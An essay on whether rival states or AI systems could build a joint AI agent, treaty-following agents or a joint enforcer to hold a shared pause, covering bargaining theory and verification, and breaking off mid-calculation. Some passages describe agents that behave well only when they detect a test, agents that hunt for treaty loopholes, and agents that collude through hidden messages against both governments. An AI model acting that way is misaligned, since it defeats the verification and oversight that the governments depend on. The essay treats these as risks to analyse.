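# Jointly Built AI Agents and Merged Values as Commitment Devices between Rivals

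## Why rivals might build one agent together

A jointly built AI agent is a proposed way for powerful rivals to strike a bargain when they don't trust each other to keep it. Two or more parties (states, companies or AI systems) design a successor agent together, give it an objective or a set of rules they have all accepted, and transfer so much power to it that none of them can break the bargain afterwards. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, described a version of the idea on a mailing list in 2008. Nobody has built such an agent. The small literature on the exact proposal consists of posts on mailing lists and forums, a few papers, and two published fictional scenarios. Much of the relevant theory comes from older work on war and bargaining.

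In this scenario, several parties each control AI strong enough to make an irreversible move, meaning one that permanently changes who holds power or which values shape the future. A party might send out machines to claim the resources of space before anyone else, disable a rival's computing centres for good, or write its present values into AI-run institutions that resist all amendment.

Suppose the parties disagree about what the future should look like, or are unsure, and want time to think. They want a shared pause in which all of them refrain from irreversible moves while they deliberate. Ordinary life, including trade, research and politics, can continue during the pause.

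Two rivals may both want a pause and still break it, because each risks being the only one that waits. Suppose, for illustration, that each party values a pause that both keep at 10, moving while its rival waits at 8, both moving at 4, and waiting while its rival moves at 0. If p is the chance that the rival waits, the expected value of waiting is 10p and the expected value of moving is 8p + 4(1 − p), so waiting is better only when p is above two thirds. A party that is 60 per cent confident that its rival will wait will therefore move first, even though it prefers the shared pause to every other outcome, and its rival can reason the same way.

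The confidence also has to last. If there is a 1 per cent risk each month that somebody breaks the pause, the pause has about a 30 per cent chance of surviving ten years. This gives the parties reason to look for a commitment device, an arrangement that makes breaking a promise impossible or very damaging to whoever breaks it, so that others can rely on the promise. An escrow account is a familiar, small-scale example. The buyer pays a third party, who releases the money when the goods arrive, so neither side has to trust the other.

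### The commitment problem

In an online exchange in 2019, Dai gave a numerical example of the difficulty. He was replying to a suggestion that wars happen only when the two sides do not both know who would win, so well-informed AIs would fight less. Suppose, he wrote, that both sides know country A would conquer country B with probability 0.9, and that the war would cost each side $1 trillion. They could instead roll a ten-sided die, with A taking over B on nine of the ten faces, which would keep the odds the same and save each side $1 trillion.

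But if the tenth face comes up, A still has its army and a 0.9 chance of winning, so it attacks anyway. B's overall chance of being conquered is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.99, and B would have done better to fight at the start.

Putting a price on the prize shows who loses from this. Suppose control of B is worth $100 trillion to each side (an invented figure; the odds and the cost of war are Dai's). The expected values, in trillions of dollars, are then:

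| Arrangement | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| War at once | 89 | 9 |
| A die roll that both sides honour | 90 | 10 |
| A die roll that A ignores if it loses | 98.9 | 0.9 |

B can foresee the outcome in the last row, so it refuses to roll, and both sides get the outcome in the first row. A's freedom to cheat has cost it $1 trillion. The stronger side therefore also has a reason to want an agreement that binds it.

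Dai considered another deal, in which B surrenders without a fight and A compensates it for giving up its 10 per cent chance of survival. This fails in the same way, because once A controls B, A can take the payment back.

Political scientists developed this account of war well before anyone applied it to AI. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon reasoned that because war is destructive, some settlement should leave both sides better off than fighting, and he asked why they so often fail to reach one. One of his answers was that the sides may know of such a settlement but be unable to trust each other to keep it. Robert Powell emphasized that answer in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). He argued that promises fail when power shifts quickly and by a lot, because a side that is growing stronger cannot bind its later self to the terms it accepts today. Rivals whose AI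 systems improve from month to month would face a severe form of this problem.

*Newcomb's Problem vs. One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Dai, 2009) asks how two players could convince each other that they would cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither cheated than if both did. "One-shot" means that they play only once, so there is no later round in which to punish a cheat. A commenter, saturn, suggested that players could look at each other's past games, so that a good record might make up for the lack of enforcement. Dai did not think this would work. A player may have cooperated because it is the cooperating kind or because it wanted others to think so, and the difference would show only in a game whose result stayed private.

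A state's record of keeping treaties gives its rivals little assurance about irreversible moves. A state that has kept every treaty for fifty years has shown how it behaves when others can retaliate. Its rivals fear a move that would leave nobody able to retaliate, and its record contains no example of that.

### Dai's proposal to merge

The proposal goes back to a July 2008 message on SL4, a mailing list about superintelligent machines and the far future of technology. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, began with two corporations that want to cooperate. They can trade, but then they bear the costs of bargaining, enforcing contracts, and missing opportunities because each knows things the other does not. Merging removes some of those costs but raises agency costs, the losses that arise because managers and employees serve their own ends instead of the owners'.

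Two AIs have the same choice, Dai argued, and merging might suit them much better than it suits corporations. The argument assumes that each AI has a utility function, which gives every outcome a numerical score, and that it acts to maximise its expected score (the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). The two AIs build a third that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions. With equal weights, an outcome that one of them scores at 6 and the other at 2 scores 4 for the new AI. During construction, each of the original AIs verifies that the new one will pursue the agreed average. Both then transfer all their information and physical assets to it.

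A merged corporation must watch its staff for as long as it exists. The third AI, if built correctly, has no private goals to watch for, so one check at the start replaces ongoing supervision. The agreement also needs no further enforcement, because the original AIs have kept nothing they could use to cheat. If A and B had both handed their armies to a third agent before rolling the die, A would have had no means of attacking even if it lost.

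A joint agent is an AI system that rival parties design and build together and give power over all of them. Value merging, Dai's weighted average, is one way to set its objective. It is also the most radical of the available arrangements. Under a milder one, each state would keep its own AI agents, but the agents would refuse any order that breaches a named treaty.

Dai also considered minds that cannot merge but can rewrite themselves. A group of these could all adopt the same combined utility function if someone, perhaps a trusted third party, enforced and verified the change. He noticed that this might stall once only two blocs remained, since there would be no third party left. Two rival superpowers start out in roughly that position. Joint construction appeals to them because each can do its own checking without relying on a third party.

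Dai's 2008 argument does not fully apply to states. It assumes AIs on both sides, which can shut down once their successor is running. A state cannot shut down, because its citizens remain, as do the officials who signed the agreement, some of whom will regret it. A joint agent would therefore have power over the states that built it instead of replacing them, and they would be much less comfortable agreeing to that. States also have no literal utility functions, so someone would have to write one for them.

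*Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) reports that two AIs that are rational by the usual standard of decision theory may be unwilling to merge into a third that is rational by the same standard, yet willing to merge into one that is not. This doesn't undermine the case for building an agent together, but it casts doubt on whether the parties would choose to give that agent a weighted average of their values.

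### Checking a new machine instead of an old one

The scheme depends on the check during construction. Dai spent one sentence on it in 2008, saying that checking a new AI seemed to him much easier than proving what source code an existing one runs. In a separate thread on the same list, he asked how superintelligences could prove their source code to each other, and another contributor, Tim Freeman, suggested a method. Dai quoted the reply in 2009 without giving its date, so it is unclear whether Freeman's idea came before or after the proposal to merge.

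In Freeman's method, entity A wants to prove to entity B that it runs source code S. A agrees to be replaced by a new entity, A′, and both A and B monitor the manufacture of A′ to verify that it runs S. A then shuts down and gives A′ all its resources, so B knows that its new counterpart runs S.

This differs from a merger, because A′ still works for A's goals and B is still a separate player. Freeman added a building procedure that each side can trust, which Dai's third AI also needs. If A and B can watch the construction of a machine that serves A, they can do the same for a machine that serves both.

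Rivals may find it easier to watch an agent being built than to inspect a finished one. *How could AIs see each other's source code?*, a question on the forum LessWrong, separates two problems: how a running system could prove what code it is running now, and how it could prove what it will run in the future. Sending over a file proves neither. Max H replied that the code a machine executes is a physical fact, which an observer can infer from evidence like any other. For instance, an inspector might attach a debugger to the processor and copy what is in memory.

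Inspectors of a rival's existing AI have to work on the rival's premises and with its cooperation. The rival can prepare for the visit, keep a second system elsewhere, or change the code after the inspectors leave. If the rivals build a new agent together, both are present from the first chip, and they can choose a design because it is simple to check. This only partly solves the problem of later changes, because neither rival keeps the means to rewrite the new agent, but the agent may be able to rewrite itself.

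Another gap is that Freeman's procedure establishes which program the new entity runs, while Dai's merger needs to establish what that program will try to do. For a short program in a readable language, knowing the first may come close to knowing the second. The gap matters more now than it did in 2008 because developers train today's leading AI systems as large neural networks instead of writing them line by line. An engineer can have an exact copy of such a network without knowing how it will behave in an untested situation. Two rivals could therefore watch every step of the construction and have a perfect record of the agent without either of them understanding it.

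Solving these problems would bring large gains, at least in theory. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that can read each other's source code before they play a one-shot game. The simplest way to get cooperation in such a game is a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, but a trivial difference in the code is enough to prevent cooperation. The paper uses the mathematics of provability to build agents that reason about what the other program will do. It proves that these agents can reach mutual cooperation with programs that differ from them, and that they never cooperate with an opponent that defects. However, the proofs assume that the programs can read each other's source code, and two suspicious rivals lack that access.

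Joint construction can supply it. In a later forum discussion, Dai sketched the idea as a game. Each player submits a program to a secure construction service, which builds one machine for each distinct program it receives. Each player then decides whether to transfer its resources to its machine. The prisoner's dilemma begins after these decisions, and each machine plays for every player that transferred its resources to it.

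Suppose two players submit the same program for a machine that will act on their behalf. The program cooperates if both have submitted it and transferred their resources, and defects otherwise. Neither gains by backing out, because the machine would then defect against the one who did. Joining is also fairly safe, since a player whose rival stays away still has a machine that defects on its behalf. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even in a game played only once. The key assumption is that an honest service constructs the machine. In practice the parties would have to construct it themselves, with each trying to make sure that the other does not slip something into it.

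Dai called Freeman's procedure quite expensive, and concluded that even superintelligences might fail to cooperate in a one-shot dilemma unless the stakes were high. A commenter, loqi, replied that the expense is a worry mainly if every pair of AIs has to repeat the procedure, and that hardware able to certify to outsiders which software it is running might make it much less expensive. For a shared pause, the expense is probably a minor objection, because the parties would build only one agent, once, with control of the long-term future at stake.

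### Holding the pause, and guarding it

Even if the check works and the parties hand everything over, the joint agent might not maintain a shared pause, because acting on a weighted average of their values does not in itself give it a reason to wait. It would presumably stop its makers from fighting, because fighting wastes things that both of them value. But it might then start claiming the resources of space at once, on behalf of both, which would end the period of deliberation that they built it to protect.

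A remark near the end of Dai's 2008 message sharpens this worry. Dai, who had earlier argued against equating intelligence with optimisation, allowed that some goals, such as finding answers to philosophical questions, do not fit the model of maximising a function. He suggested that a mind could perhaps satisfy those goals first and treat whatever remained as optimisation. Parties who merge their values to gain time for thinking would reverse that order, fixing their objective before they know what they want.

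The second question is whether the agent's makers could still correct it if they got something wrong in its mandate or changed their minds. To hold a pause against states or companies with powerful AI, the agent must be able to stop any of them, and a party that it can stop will have a hard time stopping it. Dai thought that, if his analysis was correct, any society of AIs might merge voluntarily into a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. A joint agent with the task of keeping the future open would come close to being a guardian, a central power that protects a period of deliberation by preventing others from ending it. If the makers did keep a way to correct the agent, one of them might be able to use it to break the pause.

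## Choosing between a treaty, bound agents, a joint enforcer and merged values

A state that hands its weapons to an AI agent designed jointly with a rival gives up far more than it would by signing an arms-control treaty, so it would first want to know whether a less drastic commitment could maintain the pause. Rivals have four options, each of which leaves them less able to cheat than the one before, but also less able to fix a mistake. They can sign an ordinary treaty and inspect one another. They can keep their own AI agents but build them to refuse orders that breach the treaty. They can build a joint enforcer, an agent whose task is to uphold an agreed text. Or they can merge their values, as Dai proposed, and let a joint agent pursue the combination.

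*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe et al., 2020) distinguishes unilateral commitments, which bind one party, from multilateral ones, which bind several. It also distinguishes unconditional commitments from those that depend on what others do. A state that scraps its AI chips regardless of what its rival does has made a unilateral, unconditional commitment, which may only hold it back while its rival goes ahead.

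A shared pause needs commitments that are multilateral and conditional, so that each party waits only if the others do. All four devices can start out that way, but they don't always stay conditional. A state can stop complying with a treaty the day it catches its rival cheating, but it has nothing left to withdraw once it has merged its values with its rival's and handed over its assets.

### A treaty with inspectors

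In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty to halt work on AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The institute has long warned of human extinction from AI. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition, and the halt could last for decades.

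The main limit is on training, the automated process that produces an AI model. The coalition would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones alone. The upper limit is low by current standards, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets the same limit and gives the speed of an H100 as 990 trillion operations per second. Sixteen of them running continuously would therefore take about two years to reach the upper training limit and about a week to reach the lower one.

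To check compliance, intelligence agencies would track down existing chips, and inspectors would have continuing physical access to them. The coalition would also restrict research, because better methods would make a chip limit obsolete. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the coalition would have to cut the 16-chip limit to less than one chip within three years to keep the same abilities out of reach. Scher and colleagues think the research restrictions could be enforced, partly because so few people, perhaps thousands or tens of thousands, have the necessary skills.

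Under a treaty, the parties would give up some secrecy and some freedom to build, but they would keep their armies, their chips and most of their say over the agreement. Scher and colleagues propose an executive council run by the United States and China that could later admit other countries. The annotated draft has a 15-seat council, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council. A simple majority could approve an inspection of a suspected site.

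Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their methods for catching secret violations do not prevent open ones. If a state withdraws, the others can apply sanctions and then disrupt its work by other means. They also acknowledge that a defector might move quickly, because the treaty leaves existing chips in place. Dai's die roll has the same weakness, because the country that lost the roll still had its army.

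The draft would also come too late for rivals who already have AI capable of an irreversible move, because it is meant to stop dangerous systems before anyone trains them. A limit on training would stop their systems from improving, but an existing system could still seize the resources of space. Scher and colleagues write that once a system exists that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would have to control the use of AI as well as its training, which would take more invasive measures.

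### What governments had agreed by November 2026

Actual agreements between the United States and China are much weaker than these drafts. In September 2026 the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council called it a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

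US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he wanted the United States and China to prevent misunderstandings and exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also cites the Chinese news agency Xinhua's account, in which Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI under human control. These are statements of principle, and the reports mention no inspections or other means of checking them.

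The summit produced promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Trump told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things". He had two years left in office, so a pause that depended on the two leaders' goodwill would last no longer than that.

The rivalry also continued during the talks. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China objected (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Trump spoke against global AI regulation at the Asia-Pacific summit in the same city (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

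The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that Trump and the heads of six technology firms had signed a separate, voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. All six firms are American, so the accord gives China little reassurance.

### Agents that refuse to break the treaty

Inspectors can count chips, but they would find it much harder to follow what AI agents are doing on a rival's behalf. O'Keefe argued in *Law-Following AI 3* that this could prevent agreements altogether. A state or company acts only through its agents, so if it can't show that they will carry out its promises, other parties have little reason to bargain with it.

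O'Keefe described two AI developers, X and Y, that consider sharing their future profits so that neither has to cut corners on safety. X worries that Y will build an agent to maximise the value of Y's shares. That agent could create a second agent that earns money in secret and posts cheques directly to Y's shareholders. The money would never pass through Y, so X would have difficulty claiming its share. The agent might also corrupt the courts that would hear X's complaint. X probably refuses the deal because it foresees these risks.

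O'Keefe's remedy is for both firms to use only advanced agents that obey the law, and to let a neutral inspector, bound by confidentiality, check them. Each firm would tell its agents to treat the agreement as binding on them and to give it full effect. In a dispute, neither firm could use AI that the other lacked, so neither could win by having better legal AI. If a term was ambiguous, the reading that put tighter limits on the agents would prevail. He thought the result would probably leave some gaps but still be a substantial improvement.

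Maas and Olasunkanmi, in *Treaty-Following AI*, adapted this approach for states. A treaty-following agent generally obeys its own state but refuses any action that would violate a designated treaty (an "AI-guiding treaty"). The treaty could look like any other, with definitions, obligations and an amendment procedure. It could also be much longer, because machines can read all of it, and negotiators could write separate rules for a single military base or undersea cable. The agent's designers use the text to limit the goals it will accept and the means it will use, so it does not need to respect the law or fear punishment.

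In one possible design, the agent looks for treaty provisions that its plan might breach and considers the plausible readings of each. If the text is unclear, it consults other rules or a tribunal's rulings. It then estimates the chance of a breach and refuses to carry out the plan if that chance exceeds an "acceptable legal risk", which the treaty could define. For irreversible moves, the acceptable risk would have to be close to zero. If an agent carried out 100 independent plans, each with a 1 per cent chance of a breach, it would have about a 63 per cent chance of breaching the treaty at least once.

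The main attraction of treaty-following agents for governments is that they might ease a trade-off between security and transparency. Inspectors who see enough to confirm that a state is complying may also learn its military secrets, a problem that has undermined past arms-control agreements. A rival would have to verify that the agents are of the approved kind and stay that way, but it would not have to watch every order that officials give.

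Agents that are loyal to their state but indifferent to the law would also make existing treaties less reliable. Officials sometimes refuse illegal orders, leak them to the press or worry about prosecution, and Maas and Olasunkanmi expect AI agents to do so much less. They cite experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat far more often than people did. An agent might also break a treaty without orders because it judged that its state would benefit. Other states could not easily tell whether the government had ordered the breach, so even an honest government would struggle to prove its good faith.

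A capable agent might still look for loopholes. It could conclude that nothing binds it, reasoning that a treaty binds states, that it is neither a state nor an official part of one, and that its designers gave it the treaty text but not the domestic law that implements the treaty. The parties could close this gap by naming the agents in the treaty. Other gaps are harder to close. A government might route a forbidden task through a department whose agents the agreement doesn't cover, or a team of agents might split the task so that each finds its own part lawful.

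Maas and Olasunkanmi also considered who is responsible for a breach. They rejected giving agents legal personality under international law, because that would separate the agents from the states that deploy them and make responsibility less clear. They would rather treat an agent's conduct as the conduct of its state, which supplies the computing power, gives the instructions and can switch the agent off. This has some legal support, although the UN's International Law Commission has written that an act of state must involve "some action or omission by a human being or group". Maas and Olasunkanmi think the people who deploy and instruct an agent could satisfy this condition. Responsibility may deter ordinary breaches, but it does little to protect a shared pause, because an injured state cannot collect damages from a rival that has taken permanent control.

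The interpretation of the treaty matters more. Under the usual rules, an interpreter starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, read in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. A neutral judge would look for the best reading, while a government's lawyers often look for a defensible one that favours their side. Maas and Olasunkanmi doubt that states would deploy agents that ignored their interests. They suggest that the parties might overlook minor differences in how the agents apply the text. But a single self-serving reading could permit an irreversible move.

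One option is a tribunal with human judges whose rulings the agents must follow. It could rule on hypothetical cases so that the agents have guidance before a crisis. But a tribunal can drift from what the parties intended. An agent that also learns from public evidence of how states apply the treaty can be manipulated. Maas and Olasunkanmi point to the Pravda network, a group of websites and accounts that published up to 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, probably to influence AI models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated its false narratives at least a third of the time.

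It is hard to make bound agents' commitment conditional on the rival's compliance. If a state's agents keep obeying the treaty after its rival breaks it, they will hold their own state back while the rival acts. If the treaty releases the agents when the rival cheats, someone can release them by faking evidence of cheating. The parties would need a trusted way to establish a breach quickly enough for the injured side to respond.

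The rivals would also have to verify the agents. Inspectors could compare a deployed model with an approved copy, or monitor its data centre's energy use. But an agent might behave well only when it detects a test, and its written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision. Maas and Olasunkanmi accept that today's systems are probably too unreliable for direct use. A government could also run unapproved agents in a hidden data centre, or train approved ones into something else.

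The more a state needs such agents, the better they could maintain a pause. If people can still run its weapons and factories, officials can bypass an agent that refuses. If only AI can run them, a refusal might delay an irreversible move until the state replaces its agents. That could give rivals time to react, which may be the most this device can achieve.

### A joint enforcer

Maas and Olasunkanmi mention a possible safeguard in which every treaty-following agent could connect regularly to a certified server, which would audit the agent's legal judgements or impose the limits itself. If the rivals built that server together and gave it the means to shut down any agent or data centre that broke the rules, it would be a stronger device, a joint enforcer. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues' fictional scenario *AI 2027* (2025) includes a jointly designed AI.

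With a joint enforcer, the rivals would have one central system to verify, and each could watch its construction from the start. They would also have less to agree on than if they merged their values. Two governments that disagree about religion, property and the purpose of space settlement could still agree on a list of moves that neither may make for the next 30 years. A party could not withdraw on its own, as it could from an ordinary treaty, because the enforcer could stop it.

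But a faulty enforcer is worse than a faulty agent on one side. Suppose a joint enforcer and each side's bound agents all have a 2 per cent chance of failing badly, and failures are independent. With bound agents on two sides, the chance that at least one side's agents fail is about 4 per cent, but the chance that both do is only 0.04 per cent. So when a failure occurs, there is nearly always an intact rival to respond. With a joint enforcer, the chance of failure falls to 2 per cent, but there may be nobody left who can correct it.

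The enforcer would also have to interpret the text it enforces, since negotiators cannot foresee every case. If it settles disputes over meaning by itself, it acts as both judge and police. If a human tribunal settles them, anyone who takes over the tribunal also controls the enforcer.

An enforcer that could disable missiles on its own authority would also face a political obstacle, because it would conflict with the principle that, according to Bessent, Trump and Xi endorsed in Shenzhen. The parties could require human approval before it used force, but if both governments had to approve, a cheating government could veto the response. If either could approve alone, it might use the enforcer against its rival.

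### Interleaving the two sides' systems

A less common proposal would make the rivals dependent on each other without building a new agent. Each side places copies of its AI systems in a single organisation, and the work alternates between them so that neither side's copies can finish anything important alone. For example, one side's systems might schedule all the jobs in a network of data centres while the other's control the power supply. Neither government has to accept a common objective, and each keeps a system it already knows.

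The protection weakens as each side learns to do the other's part. It lasts only while a defector would need more time to replace its rival's half than the rival would need to respond.

Close cooperation between AI systems also brings risks. Maas and Olasunkanmi discuss "alloy agents", in which several models take turns in one chain of reasoning and each treats the earlier steps as its own. One compromised model could insert a flawed legal argument that the others then accept. They also warn that agents might collude by hiding messages in their communications. Systems meant to check each other could then cooperate against both governments.

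### Testing the case for merging

Dai argued that merging would spare two AIs the bargaining, enforcement and missed opportunities that come with trading, without the agency costs of a merged corporation. Merging compares less favourably when the parties are states that could use bound agents or a joint enforcer instead.

Parties that merge their values must decide once, at the start, how much each side's values will count in every later decision. With so much at stake, both have a strong reason to hold out for better terms. Trading partners can instead settle one exchange at a time and learn from each. Merging does avoid later haggling, which could save a lot of effort over centuries, but capable AI negotiators should make ordinary bargaining easier too.

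Dai's argument is stronger on enforcement, because parties that have transferred everything cannot cheat. But a joint enforcer would provide much the same protection without a merged objective.

Merging has a clearer advantage in finding trades that benefit both sides. An agent that knows everything both sides know, and cares about both sides' goals, could find exchanges that neither would have proposed. It might discover that one side cares mostly about Earth and the other mostly about distant galaxies, and give each more of what it wants. The parties would have to reveal their secrets to get this benefit, and intelligence agencies would resist.

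Agency costs are the weakest part of the case for states building a joint agent today. They disappear only if the states build the agent correctly, and Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can set a modern AI's goal by adjusting its internal numbers by hand. A corporation can dismiss a disloyal manager, but states may be unable to correct or replace a disloyal joint agent, so they would be exchanging many small, recoverable losses for a small risk of losing everything.

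Merging is therefore better than a joint enforcer mainly because it is more efficient, and efficiency matters less during a pause. Parties that want time to deliberate mostly need everyone to refrain from certain moves, and a written agreement can list those moves. They would have a better reason to merge after deliberating.

### When to accept a stronger device

| Device | What the parties promise | What they must verify | Power they give up | Main way it fails |
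|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty with inspections | To stay within agreed limits | Chips, training runs and research | Some secrecy and freedom to build | A party cheats in secret or walks out |
| Treaty-following agents | To use only agents that refuse to breach the treaty | That every important agent is of the approved kind and stays so | The use of AI for forbidden acts | A party replaces its agents, or they find a loophole |
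| Interleaved systems | To do essential work only together | That neither side can do the work alone | Independent control of essential work | One side learns the other's part, or the systems collude |
| Joint enforcer | To submit to an agreed text | The enforcer's design, behaviour and control over force | The ability to resist enforcement | It misreads the text, or someone captures it |
| Merged values | To let one agent pursue a combined objective | What the agent is actually trying to do | Nearly all independent power | It pursues the wrong objective and nobody can stop it |

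A party should not accept a stronger device merely because the weaker one is unreliable. It should compare the risk that the pause breaks with the risk that the device itself goes badly wrong. Let V be the value of a pause that holds, F the value of the outcome if the pause breaks, and L the value if the stronger device goes wrong. The weaker device holds the pause with probability q. The stronger one always holds it unless it goes wrong, which happens with probability e. The stronger device is then better when

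e < (1 − q)(V − F) / (V − L).

Suppose a successful pause is worth 10, a race in which both sides move is worth 4, and a failed joint agent is worth 0. If an ordinary treaty has a 30 per cent chance of lasting, the party should accept a joint agent with up to a 42 per cent chance of going wrong. If the treaty has a 90 per cent chance of lasting, the party should accept at most a 6 per cent chance.

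These limits depend heavily on how bad a failed joint agent would be. If the party values that outcome at −90, because the agent might permanently impose something almost nobody wants, the limits fall to 4.2 per cent and 0.6 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a government could reasonably call a treaty fragile and still refuse to replace it with a joint agent.

The comparison also assumes that the parties can estimate e, which they currently can't do with much confidence. They could improve the estimate by starting with a weaker device. Scher and colleagues recommend introducing their own treaty in stages, starting with confidence-building and transparency, as arms-control agreements have often done. Rivals could likewise use treaty-following agents for inspections or trade before relying on them to restrain armies, and record every disagreement over the text. If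 the agents kept finding clever exceptions in a trade agreement, neither side should put a similar system in charge of its missiles.

Waiting is also risky, because a rival may be about to make an irreversible move. A party facing that risk might reasonably accept a joint enforcer it would otherwise reject. It would still need some assurance that the enforcer wouldn't fail and do more harm than the race it was meant to prevent, and some means of leaving or amending the arrangement if it did.

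## Combining two sets of values into one objective

Parties that merge their values have to tell the joint agent how to trade off one side's wishes against the other's. They could avoid most of this work by building a joint enforcer instead, but they would still have to bargain over the text it enforces, so the problems with fallbacks and threats described below apply there too.

Suppose a joint agent can carry out one of three plans for the long-term future, and that parties A and B score them as follows (the numbers are invented):

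| Plan | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 10 |
| Z | 6 | 6 |

Plan Z is neither party's first choice, but both prefer it to a fair coin toss between X and Y, which would give each an expected score of 5.

### Harsanyi's weighted sum

Dai's proposal to maximise a weighted average rests on a theorem from the economist John Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Suppose every member of a group ranks uncertain prospects by expected utility, and the group wants a collective utility function that never contradicts a unanimous preference. A forum writer known as Diffractor explains in *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)* that the collective function must then be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, with no negative weights, plus a constant that doesn't affect any choice.

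The computer scientists Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, restate this for an agent that serves two parties over time. They look for a policy, a rule that fixes what the agent will do after any series of observations. If the parties share the same beliefs about the world, a policy is Pareto-optimal (neither party can do better without the other doing worse) exactly when it maximises

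w × (A's utility) + (1 − w) × (B's utility)

for some fixed weight w between 0 and 1.

The proof is mostly geometry. Each policy is a point, with A's expected score on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical. The agent can choose between two policies at random, so every point on the line between them is also available. The points therefore form a convex shape, and the Pareto-optimal policies lie along its upper right edge. Through any point on that edge one can draw a straight line with the whole shape on one side, and the slope of the line gives the weights.

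In the example, the edge runs from Y through a corner at Z to X. If w is A's weight, the weighted sum is 10w for X, 10(1 − w) for Y and 6 for Z. The agent therefore picks Y if w is below 0.4, Z if w is between 0.4 and 0.6, and X if w is above 0.6.

The theorem gives the form of the parties' objective but does not determine w, which is the part they will fight over. It allows even w = 1, which serves one party and ignores the other. Critch (2017) points out in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that such a policy is Pareto-optimal, but two nations would be unlikely to agree to it.

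### Weights without units

Equal weights have no meaning until somebody fixes the units of each party's utility function. A utility function only records what a party prefers, including which gambles it would take, and doubling all its numbers leaves those preferences unchanged. Suppose B doubles its scores, so that Y is worth 20 to it and Z is worth 12. B's preferences are the same, but an agent with equal weights now scores X at 5, Z at 9 and Y at 10, so it switches from the compromise, Z, to B's favourite plan, Y.

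An obvious fix is "min-max" rescaling, which adjusts both functions so that each party's worst outcome counts as 0 and its best as 1. The forum post *Gains from trade* describes an attempt at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, to find a single way to settle negotiations or merge competing moral theories. The researchers thought a weighted sum was clearly right, but every way of choosing the weights had problems. Min-max rescaling had the most good properties, though the post still calls it very silly.

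In the example, adding a plan that nobody would choose can change the agent's decision. Suppose there is a fourth plan, which A dreads and scores at −90, and which B scores at 0. A's scale now runs from −90 to 10, so the difference between X and Y takes up only a tenth of it. The rescaled scores add up to 1 for X, 1.56 for Z and 1.9 for Y, so the agent switches from Z to Y. A gets the plan it likes least of the original three because it dreads the fourth.

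Weighted sums also tend towards extremes. Suppose the parties are dividing 100 galaxies, and each cares about the hundredth as much as the first. With a weight of 0.51 for A, the agent gives A all 100, and with 0.49 it gives A none. Critch suggests curving the utility functions slightly, which would let the agent choose a division in between. The parties could also write shares into the agreement instead of using weights, as in a fictional scenario from 2026 that splits space 50/25/25.

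Another worry, raised by a commenter in Dai's 2019 exchange, is that one party's values might turn out to be much easier to satisfy than the other's, so the agent would ignore the harder ones. In the example, a discovery after the handover might make X worth 16 to A instead of 10. With equal weights, X would then score 8 against Z's 6, and B would get nothing.

If a similar discovery was equally likely to favour B, each party would have expected an average of 8, which is better than 6. The commenter came to accept that parties with the same beliefs and unlimited reasoning might well agree on a fixed weight. That seems right, but a party that accepts a fixed weight for the higher average should understand that it may be giving up the compromise.

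### Bargaining from a fallback

In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash proposed a way to choose an outcome without common units. Each party has a fallback, which is what it gets if the talks fail. A party's gain from a plan, or from a lottery between plans, is its expected score minus the score of its fallback. Nash's method chooses the plan or lottery with the largest product of the two parties' gains. If B doubles its scale, every product doubles too, so the choice stays the same.

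Nash showed that only his rule meets four conditions, listed in *Bargaining via Weber's law* (2024). Rescaling a party's utility must not affect the outcome. Parties in interchangeable positions must get the same. The outcome must be Pareto-optimal. Removing an option the parties would not have chosen must not change their choice, a condition known as independence of irrelevant alternatives.

If both parties have a fallback of 0, the product is 36 for Z and 0 for X and Y. A fair coin toss between X and Y gives 25. No other lottery gives a higher product than Z, so the parties agree on Z.

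Now suppose A is ahead in the race to build powerful AI and expects 4 if the talks fail, while B still expects 0. Z gives gains of 2 and 6, with a product of 12. A lottery that gives X with probability t, and Z otherwise, does better for some values of t, because its product is

(2 + 4t)(6 − 6t) = 12 + 12t − 24t²,

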